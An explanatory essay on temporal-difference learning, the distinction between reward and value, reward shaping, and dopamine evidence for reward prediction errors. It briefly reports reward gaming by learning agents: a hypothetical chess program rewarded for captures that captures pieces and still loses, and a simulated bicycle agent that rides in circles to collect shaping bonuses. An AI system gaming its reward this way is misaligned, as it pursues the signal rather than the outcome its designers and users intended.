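# Do learned value estimates remove the difference between immediate reward and foresight?

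## Reward, value and the prediction error

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, where a reward is a number that arrives after an action. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, one of its central methods, the agent keeps a running prediction of the reward still to come and learns from every change in that prediction. A chess program can therefore learn from its tenth move without waiting for checkmate. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto received the 2024 Turing Award for developing the modern field of reinforcement learning.

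The method's learning signal arrives immediately but contains a prediction about everything that comes afterwards. Some people conclude that an agent with such a signal needs no separate foresight, because doing what looks best now is the same as doing what is best in the long run. Whether they are right depends on exactly what the signal contains. The definitions needed to describe it come mostly from Sutton and Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (1998, second edition 2018).

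### States, rewards and returns

Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a loop between an agent and its environment. At each time step t, the agent receives a description of its situation, the state Sₜ, and picks an action Aₜ. One step later, it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and enters a new state Sₜ₊₁. The agent's policy, π, is the rule by which it picks actions in each state. A policy may include chance, such as going left 70% of the time. The states must have the Markov property, which means that each state includes everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

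The agent's objective is the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each reward is multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count for nearly as much as near ones. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends. For example, if γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 10.

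A small example is enough to explain the remaining concepts. It has three states in a row, A, B and C, with γ = 0.9. Moving on from A leads to B, and moving on from B leads to C, each with a reward of 0. Moving on from C gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. At A there is also an exit, which gives an immediate reward of 2 and ends the run.

An agent at A that compares only the next rewards will exit, since exiting gives 2 and going on gives 0. But the return from going on is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the agent gets 6.1 less by exiting.

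### Values

A value function gives the expected return from each state under a policy π. In symbols, V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s], where E is the average over all chance outcomes while the agent follows π. The action-value function Q(s, a) gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on.

Under the policy that always goes on, the values of A, B and C are 8.1, 9 and 10. At A, going on has an action value of 8.1 and exiting has an action value of 2, so ranking the actions by value reverses their ranking by reward. State values depend on the policy. If the agent flips a fair coin at A, the value of A drops to 5.05, halfway between 2 and 8.1, while B and C keep their values because the policy after A is unchanged.

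There is a shortcut to these numbers. A return is the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step, so values must obey a similar rule, the Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s]

The value of B is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the value of A is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the value of B is right, we can use it to calculate the value of A without tracing the whole future from A.

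The optimal value function, V*, assumes the best possible policy. Its version of the equation uses the value of the best action at each state instead of averaging over the policy's actions, so V*(A) is the larger of 2 and 8.1. An agent that knows V* can act optimally by picking the action with the highest sum of reward and discounted next-state value. Much of the argument about foresight depends on this fact.

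Computing V* is easy with three states. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. A practical agent therefore uses a value estimate, a learned approximation of V* that may be wrong.

Sutton and Barto distinguish reward from value in *Introduction*, the first chapter of their book. Reward is what is good immediately, while value is what is good in the long run, given the states likely to follow and the rewards available in them. They compare reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more farsighted judgement of how pleased to be with one's situation. Rewards come first because values are predictions of them, and the only purpose of estimating values is to get more reward. Yet agents should choose actions by value, as in state A, where the better action brings no immediate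 reward. They add that values are much harder to obtain, because the environment supplies rewards more or less directly, whereas the agent has to estimate values, and keep re-estimating them, from its own experience.

### Learning from the next estimate

TD learning does the estimating. Its simplest form, TD(0), works as follows. The agent moves from state s to state s′, receives reward r, and adjusts its estimate for the state it has just left:

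V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity in brackets is the TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the Bellman equation turned into a correction. If the estimates were exactly right, the two sides of the equation would agree on average, so δ would average zero. δ is positive when the step turns out better than the old estimate implied and negative when it turns out worse. Neuroscientists call a brain signal that behaves like δ a reward prediction error, and dopamine is the usual candidate. In their textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, Sutton and Barto call TD(0) a bootstrapping method because it moves one estimate towards a target that contains another.

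In the three-state example, every estimate starts at 0, and the agent walks from A to the end several times under the policy that always goes on. With α at 1, each update replaces the old estimate entirely.

| Pass | δ on leaving A | δ on leaving B | δ on leaving C | Estimates afterwards (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0, 0, 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0, 9, 10 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 8.1, 9, 10 |
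| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.1, 9, 10 |

On the first pass, the only prediction error comes from the reward of 10 at the end. On the second, leaving B still gives no reward, but the agent arrives in C, which now has an estimated value of 10, so δ is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The third pass updates the estimate for A. By the fourth, the estimates are correct and the errors are zero, although the agent still receives 10 every time it leaves C.

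A step size of 1 suits only a world without chance, because it moves each estimate all the way to the latest outcome. With α = ½, the same spread is slower and less sharp. The estimates are 0, 2.25 and 7.5 after two passes, and about 7.7, 8.9 and 10.0 after ten.

The agent in the table continues regardless of its estimates. If it had instead chosen, from the first pass, the action with the highest sum of reward and discounted estimate of the next state, it would have compared 2 with 0, taken the exit every time, and never found the 10. Learners that choose by their own estimates therefore need some exploration. Sutton and Barto's tic-tac-toe player in *Introduction* mostly moves to the position with the highest estimated chance of winning, but occasionally picks at random among the other moves.

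If the trained agent takes the exit once, it receives a reward of 2, and the TD error is 2 + 0.9 × 0 − 8.1 = −6.1. Before training, the same exit with the same reward would have produced a TD error of +2. So the TD error, though immediate, can correctly be negative for a rewarded action that is a mistake in the long run, but it reflects long-run consequences only as well as the value estimates do.

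Popular accounts often conflate reward and TD error. *A Rewarding Line of Work*, a Communications of the ACM article on the Turing Award, says that a chess move that raises the predicted probability of winning "counts as an immediate reward". This conveys the idea, but strictly, the reward in chess comes only with the result. A good move produces a positive TD error, which the program computes from its own predictions.

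### Why not wait for the outcome?

Monte Carlo methods instead move each estimate towards the actual return, added up once the run is finished. The slides for McGill University's *Lecture 7* (2026) give both this update and the TD update, and the formulas differ only in the target, which is the actual return Gₜ for Monte Carlo and r + γV(s′) for TD(0).

In the three-state example, a Monte Carlo learner, which waits for the actual return, learns faster than a TD learner. With α = 1, it has all three values right after a single pass. The two methods are more closely related than they look. As long as the estimates stay fixed during a run, the error in a state's estimate (actual return minus estimate) equals the discounted sum of the TD errors from that state on. On the first pass the TD errors are 0, 0 and 10, so the error in the initial estimate for A is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

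Part of the advantage of not waiting for the final outcome is practical. Sutton and Barto give the example of a driver who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip home. Twenty-five minutes later, the driver is stuck in a traffic jam on the highway and expects to need another 25. A Monte Carlo learner can't revise the original 30-minute estimate until the driver gets home, whereas a TD learner immediately shifts it towards 50. Some tasks never end, so they have no final outcome to wait for.

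The other part is statistical, and the case for it goes back to the paper that established temporal-difference (TD) learning, Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988). Sutton credited earlier programs with using the idea, above all Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers player, which adjusted its evaluation of each position based on its evaluation of the next. But those programs used it as one part of a larger system, and there was little theory of why it worked. Sutton studied it on its own as a general way of learning to predict, whether or not the learner has a goal. His opening example is a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a TD learner immediately raises its prediction for days like Monday. A conventional learner waits until Saturday, then raises or lowers its prediction depending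 on whether it rained.

It seems odd that a guess could be a better teacher than the truth. Sutton answers with a board game. Long experience has shown that a certain position loses 90% of the time. One day a player reaches a position that is entirely new, passes from it into the bad one, and wins anyway. A learner that goes by outcomes files the new position under wins. A TD learner files it under positions that lead to trouble, which is more likely to be correct, since the win was mostly luck. Sutton also describes where this goes wrong. If the bad position always wins when the player has come to it through the new one, the TD learner may do worse, because it treats the bad position as the same thing however the player got there. (In the textbook's terms, the states lack the Markov property.)

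Sutton tested the claim on a random walk along a row of seven states. Each walk began in the middle, moved left or right with equal probability, and stopped at either end, and the learner had to predict the chance of finishing on the right. He compared a family of methods that differ in a setting λ, which ranges from 0 to 1. At λ = 1, each change in prediction adjusts all the earlier predictions in the walk equally, which gives the same result as learning from the final outcome. At λ = 0, which is TD(0), it adjusts only the latest one. He made 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learners could go over a set repeatedly until their predictions settled, TD(0) had the lowest error and learning from outcomes the highest. When they went through it only once, learning from outcomes again did worst, but the best λ was near 0.3. Sutton explains the shift partly by the fact that under TD(0)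 information about the outcome moves back only one state per pass, as the table above shows.

The paper also contains the first proof that a TD method converges. It shows that the predictions of linear TD(0) approach the true expected outcomes on average if the step size is small enough. The proof assumes that the process eventually stops, that its next state depends only on the present one, and that the descriptions of the states are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). Sutton extended the result to outcomes that accumulate along the way, without discounting. The theorem applies to predicting a process that stays the same during learning, and does not cover a large neural network or an agent whose policy changes as it learns.

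### From prediction to choice

TD(0) on its own only evaluates a policy. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, applies the same kind of update to action values. Its target is r plus γ times the highest estimate available in the next state, so the estimates move toward the optimal values even while the agent explores. An actor-critic method combines an actor, which holds the policy, with a critic, which estimates values, and uses the TD error to make the action just taken more or less likely. In the example, a trained critic would push the actor away from the exit despite the reward of 2 there. Model-based look-ahead works out consequences at the moment of choice. An agent at A with a model of the three states could follow the route to C in the model, add up the discounted rewards and get 8.1 without having stored that value.

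## The argument that foresight is already in the immediate signal

Computer scientists call a procedure greedy if it picks whatever looks best by its immediate consequences, even when that rules out something better later. Taking the exit at state A for a reward of 2 is greedy. But Sutton and Barto write in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that a greedy agent acts optimally in the long run if it judges immediate consequences by V*, the optimal value function. V* already includes the rewards of all future behaviour, so it turns long-run return into "a quantity that is locally and immediately available for each state". An agent with optimal action values can look up the best action for its present state without searching even one step ahead or knowing how its environment works.

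They illustrate this with a grid of 25 squares and γ = 0.9. The agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving one square on the top row and 5 for leaving another. When it stands between them, stepping onto either gives a reward of 0, so the next reward can't help it choose. The optimal values of the two squares are 24.4 and 19.4, so after discounting, the steps are worth 22.0 and 17.5. The 24.4 includes the next reward of 10 and another every five steps forever, and the agent can use this value without repeating the calculation.

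In his podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel raised the harder case of a start-up founder who may work for ten years towards a single billion-dollar payout. He asked how an AI system could learn from such a rare reward. Sutton replied that TD learning already does this on a smaller scale. In chess, capturing a piece raises the predicted chance of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the capture. Similarly, a founder who makes progress becomes more confident of the payout, "and that rewards the steps along the way".

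For example, suppose the founder gives the payout a 1% chance. Ignoring discounting, the value estimate is $10 million. Signing a large customer raises the chance to 3% and the estimate to $30 million, so the TD error is +$20 million, years before any payout.

The textbook passage is about choosing and Sutton's reply is about learning, but both account for the distant future through the value estimate. If the founder's estimate doesn't reflect that the new customer is about to go bankrupt, the same +$20 million reinforces a mistake.

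### The five premises

From here it is a short step to the conclusion that an agent can choose well by its immediate signal alone, and the philosopher Peter Railton has defended moral intuition along similar lines. The conclusion depends on five premises:

1. One-step choice using V* gets the highest possible expected return.
2. Learning brings the value estimate close enough to V* for one-step choices to remain good.
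3. The estimate still applies when the agent uses it. The environment, the goal and the agent's own later behaviour are still the ones the estimate assumes.
4. The reward ranks outcomes correctly, by the standards of whoever judges the agent's choices.
5. The consequences that matter occurred in training.

Only premise 1 is a mathematical claim. The others are about a particular agent in a particular environment, so they can hold for one agent but not another.

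Premise 2 says "close enough" because exact values are usually out of reach, as in backgammon. Besides enough computing power, Sutton and Barto write, calculating V* directly takes accurate knowledge of the environment and states with the Markov property, and these conditions rarely all hold. (There is a limit to how much return a small error can cost, and it depends on γ.)

On premise 4, Sutton and Barto warn designers to reward a chess program only for winning. If the program were also rewarded for capturing pieces, it might find a way to capture them and still lose the game. Sutton's chess example fits this rule, since a capture there gets credit only if it raises the predicted chance of winning. A capture that leads to a loss should lower that prediction. But a value estimate can't correct a bad reward in this way, because it predicts that same reward.

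Premise 5 overlaps with premise 2, but it is listed separately because an estimate can be accurate in the states that training visited often and badly wrong elsewhere. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, played with exceptional skill, but Sutton and Barto think it may have made bad decisions in a large fraction of all possible positions, ones that never arise in games against experts. They present this as an advantage of reinforcement learning, which can put most of its effort into common situations. That is sensible as long as mistakes in rare situations aren't enormously worse than mistakes in common ones. An agent also can't count on its experience of common states to carry over to rare ones. Sutton told Patel that the field has no good methods for making learning in one state generalise well to another.

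### Proof of the first premise

The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, the Markov property and a γ below 1.

It starts from the Bellman equation for V*, which takes the best first action instead of averaging over a policy's actions. The equation relies on the Markov property, because the best return from the next state mustn't depend on how the agent got there:

V*(s) = maxₐ E[R₁ + γV*(S₁) | S₀ = s, A₀ = a]

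One-step choice means picking an action that reaches this maximum. For an agent that always chooses this way, starting from s, we can therefore drop the "max" and average over what the agent actually does:

V*(s) = E[R₁ + γV*(S₁)]

The same equation holds at S₁, where the agent chooses in the same way. Substituting it gives V*(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²V*(S₂)], and after n substitutions:

V*(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ + γⁿV*(Sₙ)]

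As n grows, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, while V* stays bounded because there are finitely many states. The last term therefore goes to zero, leaving the expected return of the one-step chooser. This return equals V*(s), which is by definition the highest expected return any policy can achieve from s.

The proof needs γ to be below 1 so that the last term vanishes. Suppose γ is 1 and an agent can either collect a reward of 1, which ends the run, or wait, which gives 0 and leaves the state unchanged. V* is 1, so waiting scores 0 + 1 and collecting scores 1 + 0. An agent that breaks the tie by waiting will wait forever and get nothing, although its value estimate is correct at every step. With γ at 0.9, waiting scores only 0.9, so the agent collects. Proofs for undiscounted problems usually rule out such cases by assuming that every policy eventually ends the run.

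### What the TD errors add up to

An agent can use TD errors in two very different ways. The link between TD errors and returns that came up with Monte Carlo methods, known as the telescoping identity, makes the difference precise. Take a run that starts in S₀ and eventually ends, and keep the value estimates V fixed throughout. The TD error at step t is δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ). Multiply each error by γ once for every step of delay, add them all up, and put the rewards first:

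δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = (R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …) + (γV(S₁) − V(S₀)) + (γ²V(S₂) − γV(S₁)) + …

Each estimate after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel like the sections of a folding telescope. The estimate for the final state has no partner, but it is zero by convention because no reward follows. What remains is the return minus the first estimate:

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = G₀ − V(S₀)

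This derivation holds even if V is inaccurate. The three-state example, which gives a reward of 2 for exiting at A and 10 after C, shows the consequences of an inaccurate V.

| Estimates for A, B, C | Next TD error: exit | Next TD error: go on | Whole sum: exit | Whole sum: go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1, 9, 10 (correct) | −6.1 | 0 | −6.1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 (untrained) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8.1 |
| 5, 1, 3 (wrong) | −3 | −4.1 | −3 | 3.1 |
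| 5, 100, 3 (wrong) | −3 | 85 | −3 | 3.1 |

In every row, the whole sum is 6.1 higher for going on than for exiting, which is the difference between the returns of 8.1 and 2. The estimate for A lowers both sums equally, and the estimates for B and C cancel out. Errors in V therefore don't affect the choice of an agent that maximises the whole sum. But to compare the sums, the agent has to consider everything that happens until the end of the run, so it gets no foresight from V.

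An agent that maximises only the next TD error makes a one-step choice, since V(A) is the same for both actions and can't affect the comparison. This agent depends entirely on V. It exits in the second and third rows, and continues in the fourth only because its estimate for B happens to be wrong in a helpful direction. The argument about foresight relies on this agent because it is the only one that acts on the immediate signal.

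### The shaping theorem

The whole-sum result is closely related to a theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding bonuses to a reward to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which bonuses leave the optimal policy unchanged. They proved that a designer can choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add this bonus to each step:

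F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is the value estimate V, the reward plus the bonus equals the TD error. So an agent that treats TD errors as its rewards and maximises their long-run discounted sum has the same optimal policies as one that maximises the original return. This holds even in stochastic environments, however inaccurate V is.

Klassen (2016) gives a short proof in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for the optimal action values and rearranging gives the Bellman equation of the task with the bonus. The optimal action values of that task are therefore Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the best action does not change.

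Klassen adds that choosing Φ = V* makes the optimal value function of the new task zero everywhere. The agent then gains nothing by considering later steps, and would choose correctly even with a discount factor of 0. This restates premise 1. The theorem allows any potential for an agent that maximises the long-run sum, but a myopic agent needs V*, or at least a potential that gives the same best actions.

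The theorem also has conditions. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in tasks that end, the potential must be zero in every final state, and that later work extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time. *Length Value Model* (2026), however, recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover one that changes along with the policy. The terms cancel only if a state's potential is the same when the agent arrives and when it leaves. If a critic revises its estimate in between, the sum has a remainder, though Sutton and Barto note in *Temporal-Difference Learning* that the identity may still hold approximately if the step size is small.

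Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added bonus may change which policy is best. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Sutton's founder would have the same problem if only positive TD errors counted, because losing a customer and winning them back would add $20 million every time. When negative errors count too, the loss subtracts as much as the recovery adds.

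Even a bonus of the right form can mislead an agent that attends mostly to the next few steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid containing a line of lava with one gap. Stepping into the lava ends the run with a reward of 0. One of their potentials, based on straight-line distance, rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Since the potential must be 0 in every final state, it was also 0 in the lava. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12.

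Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so only the original reward separates the two outcomes, and dying is never optimal. But the algorithm learned from individual rewards and short-run sums. As the analysis predicted, this potential more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training, before the agent had learned the optimal policy, which stayed the same throughout.

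Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, adding a potential-based bonus produces the same updates as using the potential to set the initial action values. A bad potential is therefore equivalent to a bad first guess. Further experience can correct that guess, but an agent that has to choose before it is corrected will act on it, which is a reason to expect the harm to come early.

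### Two readings of the conclusion

"The agent needs no separate foresight" can mean that it doesn't have to compute consequences when it chooses, or that it needs nothing beyond the signal to choose well. The first is a claim about when consequences are computed, and the proof above shows that an agent can in principle rely entirely on earlier computation. A real agent can do this only if its estimate is accurate enough and still applies. The reward doesn't have to be right, since an agent can foresee consequences perfectly and still pursue a bad goal. The important consequences don't have to occur in training either. Someone who knows the rules of a small game can calculate V* without playing it, and an agent can then use the stored results.

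The claim that the agent needs nothing else is much stronger and requires all five premises. "Well" now means well by the standards of the people affected, so the reward must match those standards. And if the agent's only source of values is its own training, it must generalise from other cases to include in its estimate any consequence that never occurred there.

Sutton doesn't make the stronger claim. In the interview with Patel, he describes an agent with four parts: a policy, a value function, a perception component that works out the present state, and a model that predicts the results of the agent's actions. The agent learns this model from everything it senses, of which reward is only a small part. Similarly, *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) discusses using a value function as a potential and describes an ideal signal that drops at the first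 error in a proof. It claims no formal guarantee of optimality, because the true value function isn't available.

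## What dopamine recordings show about reward prediction

Animals may already learn from a signal like the TD error. In the 1990s, neuroscientists noticed that dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys fire in a pattern that closely matches it. These neurons release the chemical dopamine in brain regions involved in motivation and choice. If the match is real, evolution has produced an immediate signal that contains a prediction of later reward.

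### The monkey recordings

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) interprets recordings from Wolfram Schultz's experiments. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then got a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. Several days later, the neurons fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell well below its resting rate exactly when the juice would have come. This was more than a second after the light, and nothing had happened in between to mark the time.

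A TD learner's errors follow the same pattern. In the table, the juice is a reward of 1 and there is no discounting.

| Event | Reward | Estimate before | Estimate after | TD error | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Light, after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | Burst |
| Juice, after training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No change |
| No juice, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Dip |

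In the three-state example, every error eventually fell to zero because each run began at A. But the monkey doesn't know when the next light will come, so its estimate is still low just before the light, and each light produces a positive error.

TD learning also explains an effect called blocking. Suppose a rat has learned that a light predicts food. If an experimenter then plays a sound along with the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food and so there is no prediction error to learn from.

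The argument about foresight holds only if the dopamine signal reflects more than the next reward. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a test of this in monkeys. The monkeys worked through a sequence of steps in which the probability of reward rose towards the end, so the discounted sum of future rewards was highest in the middle. The dopamine responses closely matched the TD errors calculated from that sum.

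A complete value estimate would also include losses, but the evidence that dopamine neurons signal them was weaker. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water didn't trigger the usual bursts, and very few of the neurons responded to cues for unpleasant events. Schultz and colleagues suggested that some other system might treat a missing reward as a punishment. (Menegas and colleagues reported in 2018 that dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce the avoidance of threats.) The bursts were also much the same for juice and for apple, so an animal that learned only from this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

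### Prediction or hindsight

Schultz and colleagues divided the time after the light into many small steps, each with its own weight in the prediction, so that their model would produce the dip at the right moment. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain tracks such intervals. Much of the current dispute is about this part of the model.

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that when something important happens, an animal learns by looking back in memory for events that came before it more often than chance would explain. In their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. A cue that causes reward becomes one of these events, so in most ordinary experiments the model produces the same dopamine pattern as a TD error.

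Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests on which the two models disagree, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, the region with the best evidence for the TD account. In the simplest test, inexperienced mice got drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine is a TD error, the first drops should produce the largest response, and the response should shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the response grew in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so the researchers ruled out the explanation that the mice were still learning to value sugar.

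Three other tests bear directly on prediction:

- A tone came 3 seconds before sugar water, and the experimenters then lengthened the delay to 9 seconds. Discounting should have reduced the response to the tone. The mice learned the new timing, but the response didn't change significantly.
- When the tone no longer led to sugar at all, the mice stopped licking in anticipation, yet the tone went on triggering dopamine well afterwards.
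- In a sequence of two cues followed by sugar, the experimenters suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. The standard TD model predicted that the mice wouldn't learn the task, but they all did.

The second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine is a forecast, because the signal stayed positive after the mice had stopped acting as if they expected sugar. But Jeong and colleagues could not rule out every TD model. They objected that the theory is very hard to refute because a modeller can always choose a different set of states.

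Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, defended the TD account with an experiment on mice. They taught the mice that odour A led to water 75% of the time and odour B never did. Then they divided the mice into three groups, one of which continued as before. The second group also got water without warning in trials that had previously been blank. The third got the same extra water, but after a new odour, C. Odour A still led to water 75% of the time in every group.

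Anticipatory licking after odour A fell only in the group that got extra water without warning. The dopamine response to A fell in both groups that got extra water, but it fell less in the group where odour C announced that water. A simple backward-looking measure can't explain the difference, because odour A came before half of all the water in both groups.

A TD model can explain this result, because the error at odour A is the discounted value estimate after the odour minus the estimate just before it. If extra water may arrive at any moment without warning, the estimate before odour A is already fairly high, so the error is smaller. If odour C has to come first, the extra water is further away in time and raises that estimate less, so it reduces the error less.

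This explanation works only if the model has suitable states. A TD model with no states for the interval between trials predicted the same response in all groups, and one that timed the interval perfectly predicted a fall in both groups with extra water. The best model assumed that a waiting mouse is unsure whether the next trial is close, but increasingly expects it to be as time passes. Qian and colleagues designed those states by hand, which leaves their model open to Jeong's objection. However, they also used TD errors to train a neural network that received only the odours and rewards, and it developed similar states by itself.

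*What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in the same journal issue, favours the TD account. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that mice may treat odours A and C as alike, because both precede the same water. If so, every reward in the third group still followed a familiar kind of cue, and a backward-looking learner, too, would keep more of its response to A.

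Other evidence is also divided. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* traces a loop between the striatum and the midbrain in which dopamine neurons respond to the discounted current value minus the previous value, as the TD formula requires. But *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learn from each reward in proportion to the time since the last one, so more cue-reward pairings per hour don't increase total learning. The usual trial-by-trial models predict that they would. *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies* also found that a causal model fitted data from rats better than a standard reinforcement learning model did.

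In a 2026 preprint, *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues argue that dopamine bursts drive an animal's response to a cue as well as contributing to learning. If they are right, licking is a less direct measure of what a mouse expects than both sides have assumed.

Both sides agree that dopamine release depends on learned links between cues and rewards. The argument about foresight rests on the more specific claim that the signal is reward plus a change in predicted return. That claim has a lot of support but isn't settled.

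### How far ahead, and in how much detail

Within the TD account, Masset, Tano and colleagues tested whether all dopamine neurons use the same discount factor (*Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, 2025). They trained mice with four odours, which were followed by water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 and 9.375 seconds. On average, the neurons responded less to odours with longer delays. (Jeong and colleagues saw no such fall when they lengthened the delay after a single cue.) But of the 50 neurons analysed, some responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay increased. The fitted discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

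These differences in discount factor seem to be properties of the individual neurons. The researchers recorded 43 of the neurons on the same day in a second task, in which the mice moved along a virtual track towards a reward. The neurons' discount factors in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45.

Having several discount factors makes it possible to distinguish a small reward soon from a large one later, which a single value estimate can't do. With a discount factor of 0.5 per second, a reward of 1 after one second and a reward of 8 after four seconds are both worth 0.5. With a factor of 0.8, they are worth 0.8 and about 3.3. A brain with both estimates can therefore work out both when a reward will come and how large it is. Masset and colleagues recovered the approximate delays from the neurons' responses to the odours.

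A mixture of discount factors may also explain why people and animals discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) had already shown in a model that many exponential discounters can together produce this behaviour.

Ordinary TD learning keeps only an average, so it gives a certain reward of 5 the same value as an even chance of 10 or nothing. In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) present a method that learns the joint distribution of reward times and sizes. They reconstructed a map of likely rewards from the first 450 milliseconds of the dopamine response to a cue in mice. This detail would be more useful to an agent that cares about risk, but the map still covers only rewards the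 animal has learned to predict.

These predictions also cover only a short time. At a discount factor of 0.56 per second, a reward ten seconds away keeps only 0.3% of its value. Even at 0.99 per second, a reward ten minutes away keeps about 0.2%. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found that different parts of the rat striatum use different time horizons, and neurons may discount less in slower tasks. But recordings from seconds-long trials are poor evidence that dopamine can guide Sutton's start-up founder through ten years of work.

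### Where the prediction comes from

Even if dopamine carries a good prediction of future reward, the brain may have used look-ahead to make that prediction. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in which animals first experienced stimulus A followed by stimulus B, with no reward. Later, B alone led to a reward. A then activated dopamine neurons, although it had never led to a reward.

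Simple TD learning can't produce this response, because it updates the value of A only when the animal encounters A, and B had no value yet when that happened. The animal must have combined two separate memories, or some other process must have carried the value of B back to A.

Dopamine may also help build the model that an animal uses to look ahead. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) artificially activated dopamine neurons in rats while the rats learned which events followed which (*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*). In all three experiments, the rats associated the earlier cues with the events that followed, but the cues gained no value of their own. This suggests that a dopamine burst can teach an animal what comes next as well as how good it is.

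### Addiction as a corrupted signal

Recordings also can't show that a reward is worth pursuing. Schultz and colleagues note that rats will press a bar to stimulate neural pathways associated with dopamine, and often prefer this to food and sex. Addictive drugs raise the question of how learning changes when something acts directly on the error signal.

David Redish proposed an answer in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). Normally, learning stops once the error reaches zero, as *Dopaminergic Modulation of Synaptic Plasticity, Its Role in Neuropsychiatric Disorders* notes. In Redish's model, a drug adds an amount D to the error and also prevents the error from falling below D. Leaving aside his treatment of delays, the formula is:

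δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

Suppose a drug gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, with D = 1 and a step size of ½. The error can never be less than 1, so the estimate rises by at least ½ every time the agent takes the drug. Without D, the estimate would settle at 10, and if D were simply added to the error, it would settle at 11. Because it keeps rising instead, it eventually exceeds the value of any alternative, and the agent chooses the drug even when something else would bring more reward. This is a mistake by the agent's own standard, since the reward is still 10, and the overestimate grows with each use.

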